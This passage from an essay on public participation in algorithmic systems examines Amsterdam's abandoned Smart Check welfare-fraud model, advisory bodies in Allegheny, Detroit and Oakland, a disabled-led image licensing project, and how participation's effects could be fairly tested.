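In Pittsburgh and in both chatbot exercises, the organisers asked people how a system should behave. Amsterdam's welfare recipients wanted to discuss whether the city should have its system, Smart Check, at all. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may ask for bank records or visit an applicant's home.

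The city presented the plan in late 2021 to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council could advise on a project but not block it. According to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that treating an applicant's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city lacked democratic control over such algorithms, and that the benefits were too small to justify processing so much personal data.

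The last argument relied on fraud being rare, at only about 3% of applications. Suppose a system checks 1,600 applications, of which 48 are fraudulent. If it catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants, it finds 38 fraudulent applications and refers 155 honest applicants for investigation. The council could see this problem without understanding the model.

The city removed age and some other variables, then continued the project. For Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), journalists from three organisations obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. An early version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly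 flagged.

In 2023 the city tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The journalists report that it also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The city says on its website that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The journalists' account seems more reliable, because they had the data and the website gives no figures.

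In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending it earlier that month. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The Participation Council's advice therefore changed which facts the model used, but did not stop the model. The city stopped it because of the test results and the political risk, 20 months after the Participation Council had asked it to. openresearch.amsterdam says citizen participation played a crucial role, and points out that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. This may be partly true, since councillors who had heard a warning about discrimination would take a bad result more seriously. But the city would probably have had to stop after such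 results even without the warning.

Stopping did not make the process fair, because caseworkers took over again, and the city's own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that did not keep up with living costs, but nobody had asked them to choose the problem. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

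### Consultation without power

Amsterdam's experience fits a common criticism that organisations ask for people's views but keep every decision for themselves. Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in 2022 that participation can make decisions seem legitimate even when the people concerned had no power to contest them. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most projects only consulted people or used stand-ins, and that the field lacked shared principles for what participation should involve.

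Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, suggest why this continues despite years of criticism. Public agencies have to document participation, and they do it in ways they can file, such as the number of meetings or a list of concerns. A demand not to build the system fits badly into such records, so it tends to disappear. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about Allegheny County's child-welfare score and police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland.

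Allegheny County reported six meetings about its screening tool. The outside participants it named were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed families the tool had scored as participants. Hotline staff could use their own judgment when they disagreed with a score, which gave them influence that families did not have.

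The Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 without public input. At a hearing in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that mainly white cities were banning the technology while Detroit used it on Black residents. The council renewed the contract. A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in urgent circumstances, which the police can define themselves.

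Oakland gives residents a stronger position. Its city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission has no veto, and its nine members are volunteers without full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested, which would make its legal right to be heard much less useful.

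The analysis relies on documents, so it can't detect influence that officials never wrote down. Pandey and Saxena also treat both Detroit's failure and Oakland's partial success as consistent with their theory, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. But the contrast between the cities supports the more modest conclusion that participation had the most effect where the law made it a condition of going ahead.

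Defenders of consultation can reply that limited input still exposes faults. Amsterdam's council identified a discriminatory variable, Pittsburgh's volunteers corrected a mistaken belief about what they wanted, and the American public noticed that a constitution neglected accessibility, though none of them could insist on changes. Exposing faults is a good reason to consult people when the alternative is not asking them. But it is a poor answer to doubts about legitimacy, because a city can fix a small fault and then use the consultation to defend a system that the people consulted rejected.

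*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which deals mainly with military and surveillance AI, proposes giving affected communities binding vetoes instead of advisory seats. If Amsterdam's council had held a veto over Smart Check, the city would have saved much of the money it spent on the model, and applicants in the trial would not have risked being wrongly flagged. But Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, doubts that the council would have accepted any version of Smart Check. If a later version had turned out fairer than the caseworkers, a veto would have kept the worse process in place. The council could reasonably answer that the city should improve the caseworkers' decisions instead, but a veto alone would not make the city do so.

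Participation also takes time. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour for up to five sessions over a year, and eight of the 23 did not finish. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many such projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay. People who tire easily or need an interpreter may drop out first, which would leave a group closer to the average than the one that began.

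### Disabled people who set the terms

A project from November 2026 gave disabled people's organisations a narrow decision that outsiders had no authority to overrule. Image generators often depict disabled people badly, and better training pictures might help. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. An international charity had recruited the organisations, and the project paid them. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen, then wrote the licence under which others could use the pictures.

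The researchers explained copyright law in a 90-minute online session and provided a form with optional clauses. An organisation could, for instance, require credit, allow use in education, or forbid pornography and surveillance. The researchers answered questions but did not steer the choices. All three organisations rejected the most permissive licence and chose one that requires users to give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

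This is closer to real power than anything the welfare recipients in Amsterdam had, but it covers only the organisations' own pictures. An AI company can refuse the terms and train on other photographs. The organisations had also agreed from the start to make the collections public, so they could set conditions on use but could hardly keep the pictures private. They doubted they could detect or punish misuse. Choksi and colleagues studied how the organisations made their choices, not whether any image generator improved.

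One person at each organisation made the final decisions, and two of the three were members of the community they represented. The board of the organisation for people with dwarfism makes major decisions by majority vote. Its representative told the researchers that long-standing families have extra influence and that places on an important committee depend on personal connections. The organisation could therefore overlook a member's unusual needs, and a developer could then ignore the licence.

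### What a fair test would compare

Participants often say they trust a system more after helping to design it, as everyone in the Pittsburgh study did. But people can trust a system that serves them badly, so a fair test would look at what happens to the people it makes decisions about, including those who never attended a meeting.

A fair test of participation would also compare it with a serious alternative. Any team that spends a year reconsidering its design will probably improve it, so a comparison with the old system would overstate the effect of participation. A second team should have the same data, time and money, and spend them on specialists or published research. If a panel of welfare recipients still finds faults that the specialists miss, that is good evidence for participation.

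A researcher could test whether power matters by randomly assigning some panels an advisory role and others a veto. The panels would have to be free to reject the project, and the researcher would have to count a rejection as a result and compare its effects with those of the system the city would otherwise have used. Several panels should work on the same question, because a single panel's advice may depend on who happened to join. The people most likely to suffer from mistakes should help choose the measures of success before the test begins.

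A researcher should also follow every request from a small group through each stage and record where it disappears. The moderators might delete it, too few people might see it, a consensus score might exclude it, or a manager might reject it. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a larger sample would help with very few of them.

Two of these comparisons would be easy to run. Lee and colleagues' models could rank the same 1,760 donations again, first with only the staff voting and then with equal votes for everyone, to show how much the other groups' participation changed the rankings. Huang and colleagues' method could be repeated with a thousand disabled adults instead of a cross-section of the public. If the new constitution contained specific requests that the original lacked, blind and deaf users could test whether a model trained on it served them better.
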